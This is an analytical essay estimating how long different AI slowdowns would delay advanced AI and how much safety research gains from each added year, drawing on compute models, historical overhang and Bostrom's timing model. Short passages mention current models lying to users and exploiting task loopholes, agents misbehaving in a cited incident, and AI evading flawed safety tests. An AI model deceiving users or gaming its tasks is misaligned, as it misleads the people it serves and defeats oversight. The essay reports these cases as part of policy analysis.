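C is the computing power used for training, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and E is the computing power used for experiments. The ratio λ/β measures how much faster algorithms improve when researchers can run more experiments. If C and E grow together, slower growth in computing power slows the growth of both C and A. Since time horizon and computing power both grew at steady rates over those years, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional.

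A slowdown in the growth of computing power delays harder milestones more than easier ones. Suppose computing power had been growing fourfold a year and now grows only twofold, which halves its growth rate on a logarithmic scale. The time horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven. Reaching tasks 16 times as long takes four doublings, so it would take 56 months instead of 28, a delay of 28 months. Reaching tasks 256 times as long takes eight doublings, so the delay would be 56 months.

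Whitfill and colleagues estimated the delay using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

One part of the model was tested on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, within which models differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers used compute. But the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. If this leveling off is real, the delays would be longer, and AI that can do week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

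The model's biggest weakness is that it rules out a software-only singularity, because it treats experiments as the only limit on better algorithms. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving the growth of computing power still lowers the growth of time horizon by 45%, instead of 50%. But the calculation leaves out AI researchers, which METR estimates have already roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic. Delays of four to seven years are therefore plausible if Erdil is right that computing power is the main constraint, but too long if Patel is right that AI researchers can largely get around it.

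### A tenfold cut during the takeoff

Even in a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model that includes AI researchers, cutting a company's research and training compute to a tenth slows progress about sixfold in the median case, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. This slowdown is relative to a company whose compute stays constant, so it would be larger relative to one whose compute keeps growing.

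Progress slows by less than a factor of ten because the company keeps the models it has already trained. Capability in this model depends on effective training compute, which is the total computing power the company has spent on training, weighted by how good its algorithms were at the time. Right after the cut, the company adds to this total at a tenth of the old speed. Its algorithms keep improving, so each new unit of computing power adds more and progress partly recovers. The recovery is incomplete because the company can run fewer experiments, so its algorithms improve more slowly than before.

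Once progress has settled, the slowdown is

N = 10^((a + d) / (1 + d))

Here *a* measures how much research depends on computing power, and *d* measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If a tenfold cut in computing power makes research 2.5 times less productive, *a* is about 0.4. With *d* at 1.7, the exponent is 2.1 / 2.7 and N is about 6. N would be 2.5 if improvements didn't get harder to find (*d* = 0), and it approaches 10 as *d* increases.

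If a two-year cap slowed progress sixfold, AI would advance by four months' worth of normal progress, an effective delay of 20 months before any catch-up growth. The actual delay could be somewhat longer, because this estimate treats progress as one continuous training run. Companies sometimes have to train a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the computing power.

The date of a limit may matter as much as its size. A milder measure would only stop computing power from growing. In the project's model, with older settings that put the Automated Coder in 2030, stopping growth at the start of 2027 delays the Automated Coder by nine years, but stopping it at the start of 2029 delays it by only about one. By 2029, companies would have two more years' worth of chips and be much closer to the milestone. The later stop would still lengthen the time from the Automated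 Coder to superintelligence from 1.3 years to about four.

### How better algorithms wear down a cap

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the time needed to make up for a tenfold cut in computing power is

ln 10 / ln 3.5 ≈ 1.8 years

After that time, a company under the cap could train a model as good as the one it could have trained at the start without the cap. But an unrestricted company would have used the better algorithms too, so if nothing else changed, the restricted company would stay about 1.8 years behind however long the cap lasted. It would fall further behind only if other companies' computing power kept growing or if its own algorithms improved more slowly.

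They probably would improve more slowly, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, progress in algorithms continues but gradually loses speed if computing power for experiments stops growing. The time needed to offset the tenfold cut depends heavily on how much speed it loses:

| Yearly gain in efficiency under the cap | Time to offset a tenfold cut |
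|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years |

The starting rate is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.5-fold estimate runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, which would put the time between eight months and three and a half years.

A cap on individual training runs would lose its effect fastest, because final training runs use only about 10% of companies' research and development computing power. Researchers could use the other 90% to look for better algorithms. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) therefore recommends limiting all of this computing power and keeping a cap on training runs only as a backup. It also points out that every improvement in chips or algorithms makes a fixed limit both easier and more rewarding to break.

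### When somebody else keeps going

If only some developers slow down, the rest determine when advanced AI arrives. Suppose the leading company stops for six months and its closest rival is three months behind. The rival catches up after three months, so the pause delays advanced AI by at most about three months, unless the rival had been copying the leader, in which case the delay might be longer.

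The AI Futures Project makes a similar estimate for countries. It thinks China is four to eight months behind the United States but would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The catch-up would take longer than the current gap, in its view, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. A pause by the United States alone could therefore delay advanced AI by at most about a year.

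Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has more room to slow down than its lead of a few months suggests. It has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and this advantage should speed up its research more as AI systems do more of that research. The United States could therefore let China get close at less risk, because it could speed up again. But its computing advantage would not give the world more time unless China also slowed down.

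*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which one company stops its capability research and resumes if no other company follows. If none does, the pause delays advanced AI by close to zero, because the company's rivals have kept going throughout. The delay could become much longer if others join.

### Catch-up growth after a slowdown

An overhang is the amount by which companies could quickly improve their AI systems if they were free to. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In one, companies catch up to the level they would have reached without the pause, so its effect is only temporary. In the other, they resume from where they stopped at the old speed, so a one-year pause delays everything after it by a year.

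Suppose a pause stops all large training runs for a year, while chips and algorithms improve at half their usual speed. The first model trained after the pause could then regain about six months of the lost year. Companies might also use the pause to prepare training data. But they would have missed the experience of building the models in between, earned less money, and had weaker AI systems to help with research. The actual delay is therefore probably between the estimates from the two models of delay.

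For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for examples of overhang, in which a pause with an outside cause is followed by rapid growth. He found only one partial match. His sources included a database with 135 entries, most showing costs and production over time, and 21 case studies from an earlier AI Impacts project.

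The matching case was the land speed record, where progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963. Jet engines had improved in the meantime, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to its old trend.

Optical fibre fits the pattern better, since progress stalled and then returned to its trend. But it stalled because engineers needed three improvements at once to make the next generation work, not because of a ban. When the United States ended its ban on alcohol in 1933, people drank less than they had before the ban, so there is no sign that producers had suddenly become much more efficient.

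Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with strict rules. Investors and talented people leave for other fields. Inputs such as chips may also improve more slowly, because a ban on AI would remove many of the chipmakers' customers. To catch up with its price trend from the 1960s, nuclear power would have to become roughly a million times cheaper after deregulation, which nobody expects.

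His search is good evidence that full catch-up is unusual, but it may be weak evidence about short pauses in AI. A company that stopped for six months would still have its staff, its chips and most of its investors. There may already be an example of catch-up in AI, if gw is right that OpenAI's pretraining has been catching up after a two-year stall. That stall had a technical cause, like the one in optical fibre, but the researchers kept working through it, as they would in a short pause.

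A reasonable guess is that companies would make up a third to a half of the time lost to a six-month pause in training. They would make up a smaller share of a ten-year halt that also restricted research and chips, though perhaps more months in total. The AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement collapsed, a great deal of computing power could be free for a very fast takeoff. That would shorten the effective delay and compress the most dangerous period.

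### Could a pause go on too long?

Some people have the opposite worry, that a pause might never end. In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would legally hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. A government could ban advanced AI outright, regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it, or keep extending a temporary pause. In 2011, for example, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a permanent phase-out.

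Barnett thinks this could happen to AI because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe enough for a restart. An overhang would make the problem worse, since a government that expected AI to advance suddenly after the pause would have good reason to extend the pause.

The low end of Barnett's range is close to the top of the earlier estimate of 1.5% to 13% for a deliberate slowdown of at least ten years. His range should be higher, because it isn't limited to slowdowns that begin before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. But another of his arguments is a reason to think a permanent ban is less likely. The price of computation has halved every two to three years for decades. Even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, their price could return to its old level within about a decade, so a ban would have to keep getting stricter to last for generations.

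A pause could also continue because nobody wants to pay for a restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on investors' momentum and that a pause "probably equals an AI winter". Without investors' money, computing power would grow only through the steady improvement of chips. At the historical rate, a hundredfold increase would take 13 to 20 years, compared with about three years at the recent growth rate of training compute.

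This is plausible for a pause of several years, since investment in railways and telecoms took 15 to 20 years to recover. It is less plausible for a pause of six months, during which companies could still sell the AI they have. The argument also leaves out algorithms, which kept improving during past AI winters.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the risk of an extremely long pause is low. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it, and later generations can decide for themselves. Grace compares people who worry about such a pause to someone who is on fire but doesn't want help, in case they can never get warm again.

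Grace is probably right about centuries, but a slowdown could last decades. Americans never forgot nuclear power, yet they went 35 years without starting a reactor that they later finished. A pause that outlasts its purpose would harm people who need the medicines or wealth that AI could bring, but it may be the most useful kind for a research plan that takes 30 years.

This possibility makes the average delay misleading. Suppose a pause has a 90% chance of delaying AI by six months and a 10% chance of delaying it by 20 years. The average delay is about two and a half years, but neither outcome is close to that. Safety research that needs three extra years would succeed only in the 10% of cases where the delay is 20 years.

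### Plausible delays by cause

The table shows the effective delay to superintelligence from each measure or event, assuming it happens early enough to matter. The figures for waiting periods and research caps come mostly from the models above, and the rest are judgements.

| Cause | What happens | Plausible effective delay |
|---|---|---|
| Company pacing | One company delays one training run by six weeks | A few days |
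| Company pacing | All the leading companies adopt a 14-day wait | About a month |
| Company pacing | All the leading US companies pause for six months | 2–4 months |
| Regulatory brake | The United States requires a 60–90 day wait | 4–6 months |
| Regulatory brake | The United States caps research compute at 15%, or pauses for a year | 6–12 months |
| Coordinated halt | The United States and China stop for six months | 2–4 months |
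| Coordinated halt | They stop for ten years and also restrict research and chips | 5–9.5 years |
| Scaling plateau | Progress runs at half speed for one to six years | 0.5–3 years |
| Investment bust | Computing power stops growing for several years | 1–5 years |
| Plateau and bust together | Progress slows and funding takes years to recover | 2–10 years |

The ten-year halt would delay advanced AI by 5 to 9.5 years if it stops 70% to 95% of progress and companies regain up to two years afterwards. The low end is 10 × 70% − 2, and the high end is 10 × 95%.

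The range for a bust is wide because the delay depends heavily on when the bust happens. If companies have already paid for the chips they need to reach superintelligence, a bust would delay it very little.

Only a long coordinated halt, or a plateau and a bust together, is likely to delay AI by more than five years. Even a ten-year halt would probably delay it by less than ten years, so only halts longer than ten years should count toward the value of a project that needs a full extra decade.

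## How much research gains from each added year

If advanced AI arrives a year late, some research projects gain a lot and others gain nothing. A team that fixes faults in current models can use the year to fix more of them. A project that is still five years from its first usable result gains nothing unless the delay continues.

### Three ways that value can grow with time

Let V(t) be the value of a research agenda if advanced AI arrives in *t* years. A delay of *d* years then adds V(t + d) − V(t), which depends on the shape of V.

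If researchers do the easiest and most useful work first, each year adds less than the one before. A logarithm describes this:

V(t) = a × log₂(1 + t)

Value grows by *a* whenever 1 + t doubles, so going from one year to three adds as much as going from three to seven. Work on known methods and current models probably gains value this way. For example, when Barnes ran debates between people, she quickly fixed several flaws before getting stuck on a harder one.

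A commenter on *a note about differential technological development*, a post by Nate Soares of MIRI, applied the same idea to AI development as a whole. The commenter considered the time from when people understand roughly how to build general AI to when that AI becomes strongly superintelligent, and guessed that each doubling of this period might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. Extending it from three years to four would then be worth about 0.2% to 0.4%, and extending it from ten years to eleven only about 0.1%.

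Other research starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. An S-shaped curve describes this:

V(t) = M / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/w))

*M* is the value of the finished work, *m* is the year when the work reaches half that value, and *w* measures how gradual the rise is. This curve may fit agent foundations, where researchers need the right concepts before they can get useful results. Neural network research similarly remained a small field for decades before making rapid gains in the 2010s.

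An S-shape can also appear when researchers must solve several problems before any of the work is useful. Suppose there are four such problems, and each has a 50% chance of being solved in any decade that it remains open. The chance that researchers have solved all four after *t* years is

(1 − 2^(−t/10))⁴

This chance rises by 6 percentage points in the first decade, 25 in the second, 27 in the third and 19 in the fourth. With only one problem, the gains would shrink from the start, falling from 50 points to 25 and then 12.5.

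The third shape is all or nothing. An agenda that needs N years has

V(t) = 0 if t < N, and V(t) = M if t ≥ N

Reprogenetics has almost no value until it is finished, because the children have to grow up before they can do research. A system for monitoring AI chips may be similar, since a half-built one can't verify a treaty. Few agendas are entirely worthless when unfinished, because AI systems may be able to continue the work.

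The table compares three hypothetical agendas. The logarithmic one has *a* = 25, the S-shaped one has M = 100, *m* = 8 and *w* = 1.5, and the last has M = 100 and N = 8.

| Years before advanced AI | Logarithmic | S-shaped | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 58 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 79 | 50 | 100 |
| 13 | 95 | 97 | 100 |

If advanced AI is three years away, a one-year delay adds 8 points to the logarithmic agenda, 3 to the S-shaped one and nothing to the threshold one. A five-year delay adds 29, 47 and 100 points respectively. The evidence for these shapes is mostly analogy, since hardly any long safety agendas have finished. But a funder who assumes that value grows in proportion to time will overestimate how much a short delay helps slow research.

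### Work that extra people can't speed up

Many slow agendas can't be finished sooner just by hiring more people. Soares illustrates this with a toy model in which making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into pieces that each take one person five years and can be done at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

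In this model, 40 people could finish everything in 25 years, with four working on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. A staff of 40,000 would still need 25 years. If advanced AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer makes success impossible, even if all 900 years of the other work get done in exchange. Soares uses this to criticise people who justify work that speeds up AI by pointing to the safety research it also produces.

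He thinks observing the behaviour of current systems is among the easiest work to divide, and theory is among the hardest. A field may build on slightly wrong concepts for years before people who learned those concepts when young see how to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, even a very large field would struggle to finish in five years.

New researchers also tend to start their own approaches instead of speeding up existing ones. Having more approaches raises the chance that one of them works, but each needs its own minimum amount of time.

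### How far AI can shorten serial work

People spend much of this serial time thinking, and AI can think faster. The mathematics results of 2026 are strong evidence that this can save years. In August, OpenAI published new results on ten major open problems. The computation would have cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). One result concerned quantum parallel repetition, which Yuen worked on for a couple of years in graduate school (Yuen 2026, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*).

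The October release was much larger. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). They took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). So a proof that might take a person years doesn't always need years of work or a large team of AI agents.

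If each group of papers corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. That is remarkable for hard open problems, but a safety agenda may need one particular theorem, and success on a different problem won't replace it. However, many of the theorems that safety research needs may be easier than these problems, and the success rate will probably rise.

A more serious limit is that mathematicians had already stated these problems precisely, and computers can check proofs. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the real product of mathematics is human understanding and that proofs were only ever a by-product. People who have to decide whether a theory of agency applies to a real AI system need that understanding, and they can't acquire it as fast as AI produces proofs.

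The experiment on measurable alignment failures is an intermediate case, because it had benchmarks but no proofs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The AI agents' best method overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents could also learn quickly because each attempt needed only about 30 minutes of training, whereas one attempt in reprogenetics can take months or years.

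Some safety research has neither proofs nor good benchmarks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. One example is deciding what a test of a weak model implies about a superintelligent one. If people train AIs to do research that reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

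Combining many results is also difficult because they can share errors. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous AI. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three pass it is 0.1%. But if half of each test's errors come from an assumption that all three share, the chance is about 5%. AI researchers with the same training may share many such assumptions, so producing research faster won't necessarily make people safer.

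Scientists usually correct such errors over time. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because people could deploy an AI after wrongly concluding that it is safe.

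Even where people can trust AI's work, some steps must wait for others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of changes and tests. AIs doing research also need to avoid duplicating each other's work, though they may be much easier to coordinate than people because new copies can start with everything the others know.

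Trammell writes about AI research in general, but safety research has the same limits. Suppose an agenda needs six years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the agenda takes 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 years instead of eight. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the two years of waiting. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how large such limits are, and suggests measuring them by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

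### The chance of finishing in time

For a threshold agenda, the value of a slowdown depends on the chance that the delay is long enough. For example, if an agenda needs eight years and advanced AI is three years away, the delay must be at least five years.

Suppose that slowdowns delay AI by a median of two years, and that a slowdown is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has lasted. The chance that the delay reaches *d* years is then

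2^(−d/2)

For five years, the chance that the agenda finishes if there is a slowdown is about 18%. If the chance of any slowdown is 15%, the overall chance that it finishes is 15% × 18%, or about 2.7%.

The assumption of a constant chance of ending may be too pessimistic. Some of the historical stops ended within about three years, but several of those that survived longer went on for decades, as laws and habits grew up around them. A distribution with a longer tail allows for this:

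chance of at least *d* years = 1 / (1 + d/2)

Under this assumption, the median slowdown still lasts two years, but one that has already lasted five years has a 58% chance of lasting another five, compared with 18% under the previous assumption. The table shows the chance of a long enough delay under each assumption, after accounting for the 15% chance that a slowdown happens at all.

| Delay needed | Constant chance of ending | Longer tail |
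|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| 5 years | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 10 years | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 30 years | 0.0005% | 0.9% |

The choice hardly matters for an agenda that needs one extra year, but it changes the answer by a factor of nearly 2,000 for one that needs 30. So the case for the slowest research depends almost entirely on the chance of a very long slowdown, which is also the hardest to estimate.

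Speeding up the research can help as much as making a slowdown more likely. If AI assistance cut the eight-year agenda to five years, the research would need a delay of only two years. Assuming a slowdown has a constant yearly chance of ending, the research would then finish in 7.5% of futures (a 15% chance of a slowdown times a 50% chance that it lasts at least two years). To get the same result without shortening the agenda, the chance of a slowdown would have to rise from 15% to about 42%.

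The example also assumes that AI would arrive in exactly three years without a slowdown. If there were a 10% chance that it would take more than eight years anyway, that chance alone would contribute more to the research's value than all the slowdowns.

### How long Bostrom would wait

Waiting also has a downside, because people who die in the meantime miss whatever medicine advanced AI might have brought. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs these deaths against the benefits of more safety research.

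Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, who have an average of about 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would raise this to around 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. A failed one would kill everyone immediately. If people had to choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would increase life expectancy whenever

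(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the risk of failure. This holds for any risk below about 97%.

But people could also launch it later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that research removes the same share, *r*, of the remaining risk each year:

P(t) = P₀ × (1 − r)ᵗ

P₀ is the risk of launching now and P(t) is the risk after *t* years. Waiting makes sense until another year of research would save fewer expected lives than the year's ordinary deaths would cost. In the basic version of the model, the best waits are:

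| Share of risk removed each year | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is longest when risks are high and research is fairly slow. It is shorter when research is very fast, because research soon makes AI safe enough, and often also when research is very slow, because waiting achieves so little.

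*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a more detailed version in which the pace of research changes. Once an AI that could become superintelligent exists, researchers can test the real system and use it in their research. In one scenario, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. A risk of 50% would fall to about 26% in the first 1.3 years, but only to about 20% over the next five. Bostrom's best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best pause after such an AI exists is a few months to a few years.

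This result depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom leaves future generations out of the calculation, though he says they matter for an overall judgement. Anyone who gives them much weight should be willing to wait far longer, because future generations would lose far more from extinction than from a delay of a few decades.

Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom considers an extreme case in which ordinary death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds before launch. In the scenario above, with a starting risk of 80%, this lengthens the best pause from 6.3 years to 18. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, but even a moderate chance of one would be a reason to wait longer.

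For slow research, the most important objection to the model is that it assumes risk falls smoothly. Suppose the risk stays at 50% until an eight-year research agenda is finished, and then drops to 5%. With the basic model's death rates, launching now gives people an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting four years lowers this to about 640, because some people die in the meantime and the risk hasn't changed. Waiting eight years raises it to about 1,100. A short pause is then the worst of the three choices, though it is often the best under Bostrom's smooth curves.

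### An early year or a late one

Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach advanced AI quickly, then pause just before using it fully. A late pause lets researchers use better AI to study models much closer to the dangerous ones. Amodei made a similar case against a pause in 2023. Some people guess that a pause could be ten times as useful once AI can do much of the safety research.

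An early pause can shorten the time available for research later. Suppose a one-year pause now lets chips and algorithms accumulate, so that AI later passes through its most dangerous stage three months faster. Researchers gain 12 months now and lose three later, so the pause is a net gain for research only if a late month is less than four times as valuable as an early one.

But that factor of ten is a guess, and it depends on AI becoming good at the right kind of research before it becomes dangerous. Training works best on tasks with quick, clear feedback, so AI may learn to write code and persuade people long before it can be trusted with philosophy or long-term strategy. In that case, the AI available to researchers during a late pause would be powerful but poorly suited to the problems they need to solve.

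A year of research done early also leaves more time to change course. Researchers who discover in 2027 that a popular method fails can try another one, but a team that discovers this a month before launch may have to use the method anyway. Agendas with many steps that must be done in order need to start early in any case.

An early pause could make a later one easier, since governments would already have inspectors and rules. Bostrom warns that it could instead make a later one harder, because people who see no benefit from the first pause may refuse a second. Waiting for the ideal moment is also risky, because if AI research is speeding itself up, that moment may last only months and nobody may recognise it in time. Even if a late pause is ten times as useful as an early one, the early one is the better goal if it is more than ten times as likely to happen.

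How people use a pause may matter more than how long it lasts. Some people would prefer a one-year pause led by an expert in controlling untrusted AI to a three-year pause led by a typical AI company leader. They expect AI to do most of the research in a late pause, so whoever is in charge must decide which models to trust, how to monitor them and which results to believe. If good decisions make research ten times as fast, a well-run pause produces in one year what a badly run pause would produce in ten.

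This argument is convincing for work that AI can speed up, but much less so for work that has to wait for slow experiments. A longer pause also gives a good manager safer options. Suppose one model makes safety research ten times as fast and has a 0.2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, while a stronger model makes it 40 times as fast and has a 4% chance. The stronger model does 40 years' worth of research in one year at a 4% risk, while the weaker one takes four years to do the same research at a total risk of about 0.8%.

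## Which research each kind of slowdown helps

A research agenda that gains a lot from one kind of slowdown may gain little from another, even if both delay advanced AI by three years, because they can leave researchers in very different conditions. After a treaty, researchers might have government money and a fixed set of models to study, while after a market crash they might have cheap computers but no funding for salaries.

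### What researchers would have to work with

The table gives judgements of how each cause of a slowdown would probably change six things that researchers depend on. "Similarity" is the likelihood that the first superintelligent AI will use much the same technology as today's models.

| Cause | Access to frontier models | Computing power | Funding | Staff | Political attention | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
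| Coordinated halt | Old models stay, no new ones | Enough to run models, little for training | Probably rises | More available | High, then fades | High at first, lower after decades |
| Regulatory brake | May shrink for outsiders | May shift to safety | Little change | Slightly more | High | High |
| Company pacing | Good inside companies | Rises inside companies | Little change | More for a few weeks or months | Moderate | High |
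| Scaling plateau | Improves for outsiders | Little change | Falls slightly | Some leave | Falls | Lower |
| Investment bust | Mostly stays | Gets cheaper | Falls sharply | Available, but few jobs | Falls | High unless the bust is long |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, is the best guide for a coordinated halt. People could still use existing models and train them further with up to 10²³ operations, and runs below 10²² would need no approval. A 30-minute training run, like those in Anthropic's study of measurable alignment failures, would stay below 10²² unless it used more than about 5,600 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The treaty's technical body could also allow larger runs for safety evaluations.

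Researchers might still lose access to some chips, because the draft requires operators to switch off any whose use inspectors can't check. The ban on research that makes general-purpose models more capable could also cover some alignment methods, because training on human feedback makes models more useful as well as safer.

The draft doesn't promise money for safety research, but it would give governments a reason to fund it, because one of its suggested conditions for lifting the halt is an alignment field that has been solving problems for years. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict. Many of them would need new work, and some could move to safety research. The restrictions could also extend to other kinds of AI that might lead to superintelligence, which would keep today's technology from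 being replaced for as long as the halt worked.

A slowdown imposed by regulation could reduce outsiders' access to models. If a law blocks the release of a dangerous model, the company's staff and official evaluators may be the only people who can study it. Resolution already expects some frontier models to stay unavailable to the public for long periods, and thinks AI companies may share them only with organisations that have very good security. A cap on capability research would free computing power, but companies could use it to serve customers instead of to do safety work.

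Outsiders have the same access problem under company pacing. Safety work inside a company would get more people and chips, but perhaps only until the pause ended.

In a scaling plateau, the best models stop improving much, so freely downloadable models would have time to catch up. Outside researchers could then study systems close to the frontier. But politicians and donors might decide the danger had passed. Companies would also have a strong reason to look for a different technology, which might eventually lead to superintelligence.

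An investment bust would hit funding hardest. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution names Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, as its only initial funder. It also expects that the OpenAI Foundation and people made rich by Anthropic's IPO may soon give far more money to AI safety. But much of this wealth depends on the value of AI companies. Suppose a donor's shares lose two-thirds of their value, as British railway shares did, and the price of renting AI chips halves. If their grant shrank in proportion, it would buy two-thirds as much computing power but pay only a third as many salaries. Research that mostly needs people would therefore suffer more than research that mostly needs chips.

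### Does alignment research need stronger models?

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would make alignment research worse. People rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and try again. During a pause, researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought people could already align pretty well. With no new failures to learn from, research would stagnate, and mistaken theories would survive because no experiment could refute them.

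Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they mostly wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose thought this work achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. Belrose also expected that in a real pause, researchers would need government approval for much of their safety work. The limits in MIRI's draft suggest this worry was reasonable.

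One part of the argument, that technical alignment research benefits from advanced models, is widely accepted. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about the 2023 debate, agrees and counts this in favour of a "surgical pause", which would begin when the available models are most useful to study. This is a reason to pause later, but Belrose opposed any pause.

One commenter on Belrose's essay doubted that alignment research needs larger models. Researchers still have much to learn from current models. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. They also note that recent models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' best efforts.

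The period before 2020 is also a poor guide to a halt today, because researchers then lacked the capable language models that would remain available if training stopped now. Theorists could also work much faster. According to Reed, Irving thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate, because AI can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs. Faster theory doesn't fully answer Belrose, since a valid proof can rest on assumptions that no real AI satisfies. Resolution proposes alternating between theory and experiments, so that each can expose mistakes in the other.

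MIRI's record is weaker evidence against theory than it may seem. Belrose wrote that MIRI had admitted that its efforts failed, and MIRI did say in 2020 that a research push had "largely failed". But that push began in 2017 and was mostly engineering-heavy work. Barnes's debate experiments, in which all the debaters were people, show that useful evidence doesn't always require a strong model.

Events since 2025 support both sides. GPT-4 was much too weak to behave as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident, so someone who had studied only GPT-4 since 2023 would probably have missed the problem. That supports Belrose's view that researchers learn new things from stronger models. But the incident also casts doubt on the idea that alignment was going well, and researchers would have far more informative models to study after a halt today than after a halt in 2023. Belrose's argument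 was fairly strong against a pause at GPT-4 and has become weaker with each new model.

A halt would still leave an important gap in the evidence. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving stressed that all of it so far comes from AI that is below human level in many ways. When models debate each other, for example, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns, while people can keep a debate going for hours. Irving sees two ways to study superintelligence without building something close to it. Researchers can design small experiments that reproduce an obstacle they expect later, or they can describe the future system mathematically. If neither works, Belrose is right about superintelligence, which is the most important problem.

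### Will today's results work on tomorrow's AI?

Irving also told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions and avoid racist remarks. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions without racism but wrote racist poems. The safety training didn't carry over to the new task, and a new generation of models might cause more trouble than a new task did.

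Suppose each generation has a 25% chance of breaking a safety method. The chance that the method survives three generations is

0.75³ ≈ 42%

and for six generations it is about 18%.

Many slowdowns would not change these figures by themselves. If companies must wait 60 days between models, they may still build the same number of generations before superintelligence, only further apart. The extra time helps if researchers use it to repair the methods that break. If they can repair 60% of them before the next model arrives, the chance of getting through one generation rises from 75% to 90% (75% + 25% × 60%), and the chance of getting through three is about 73%.

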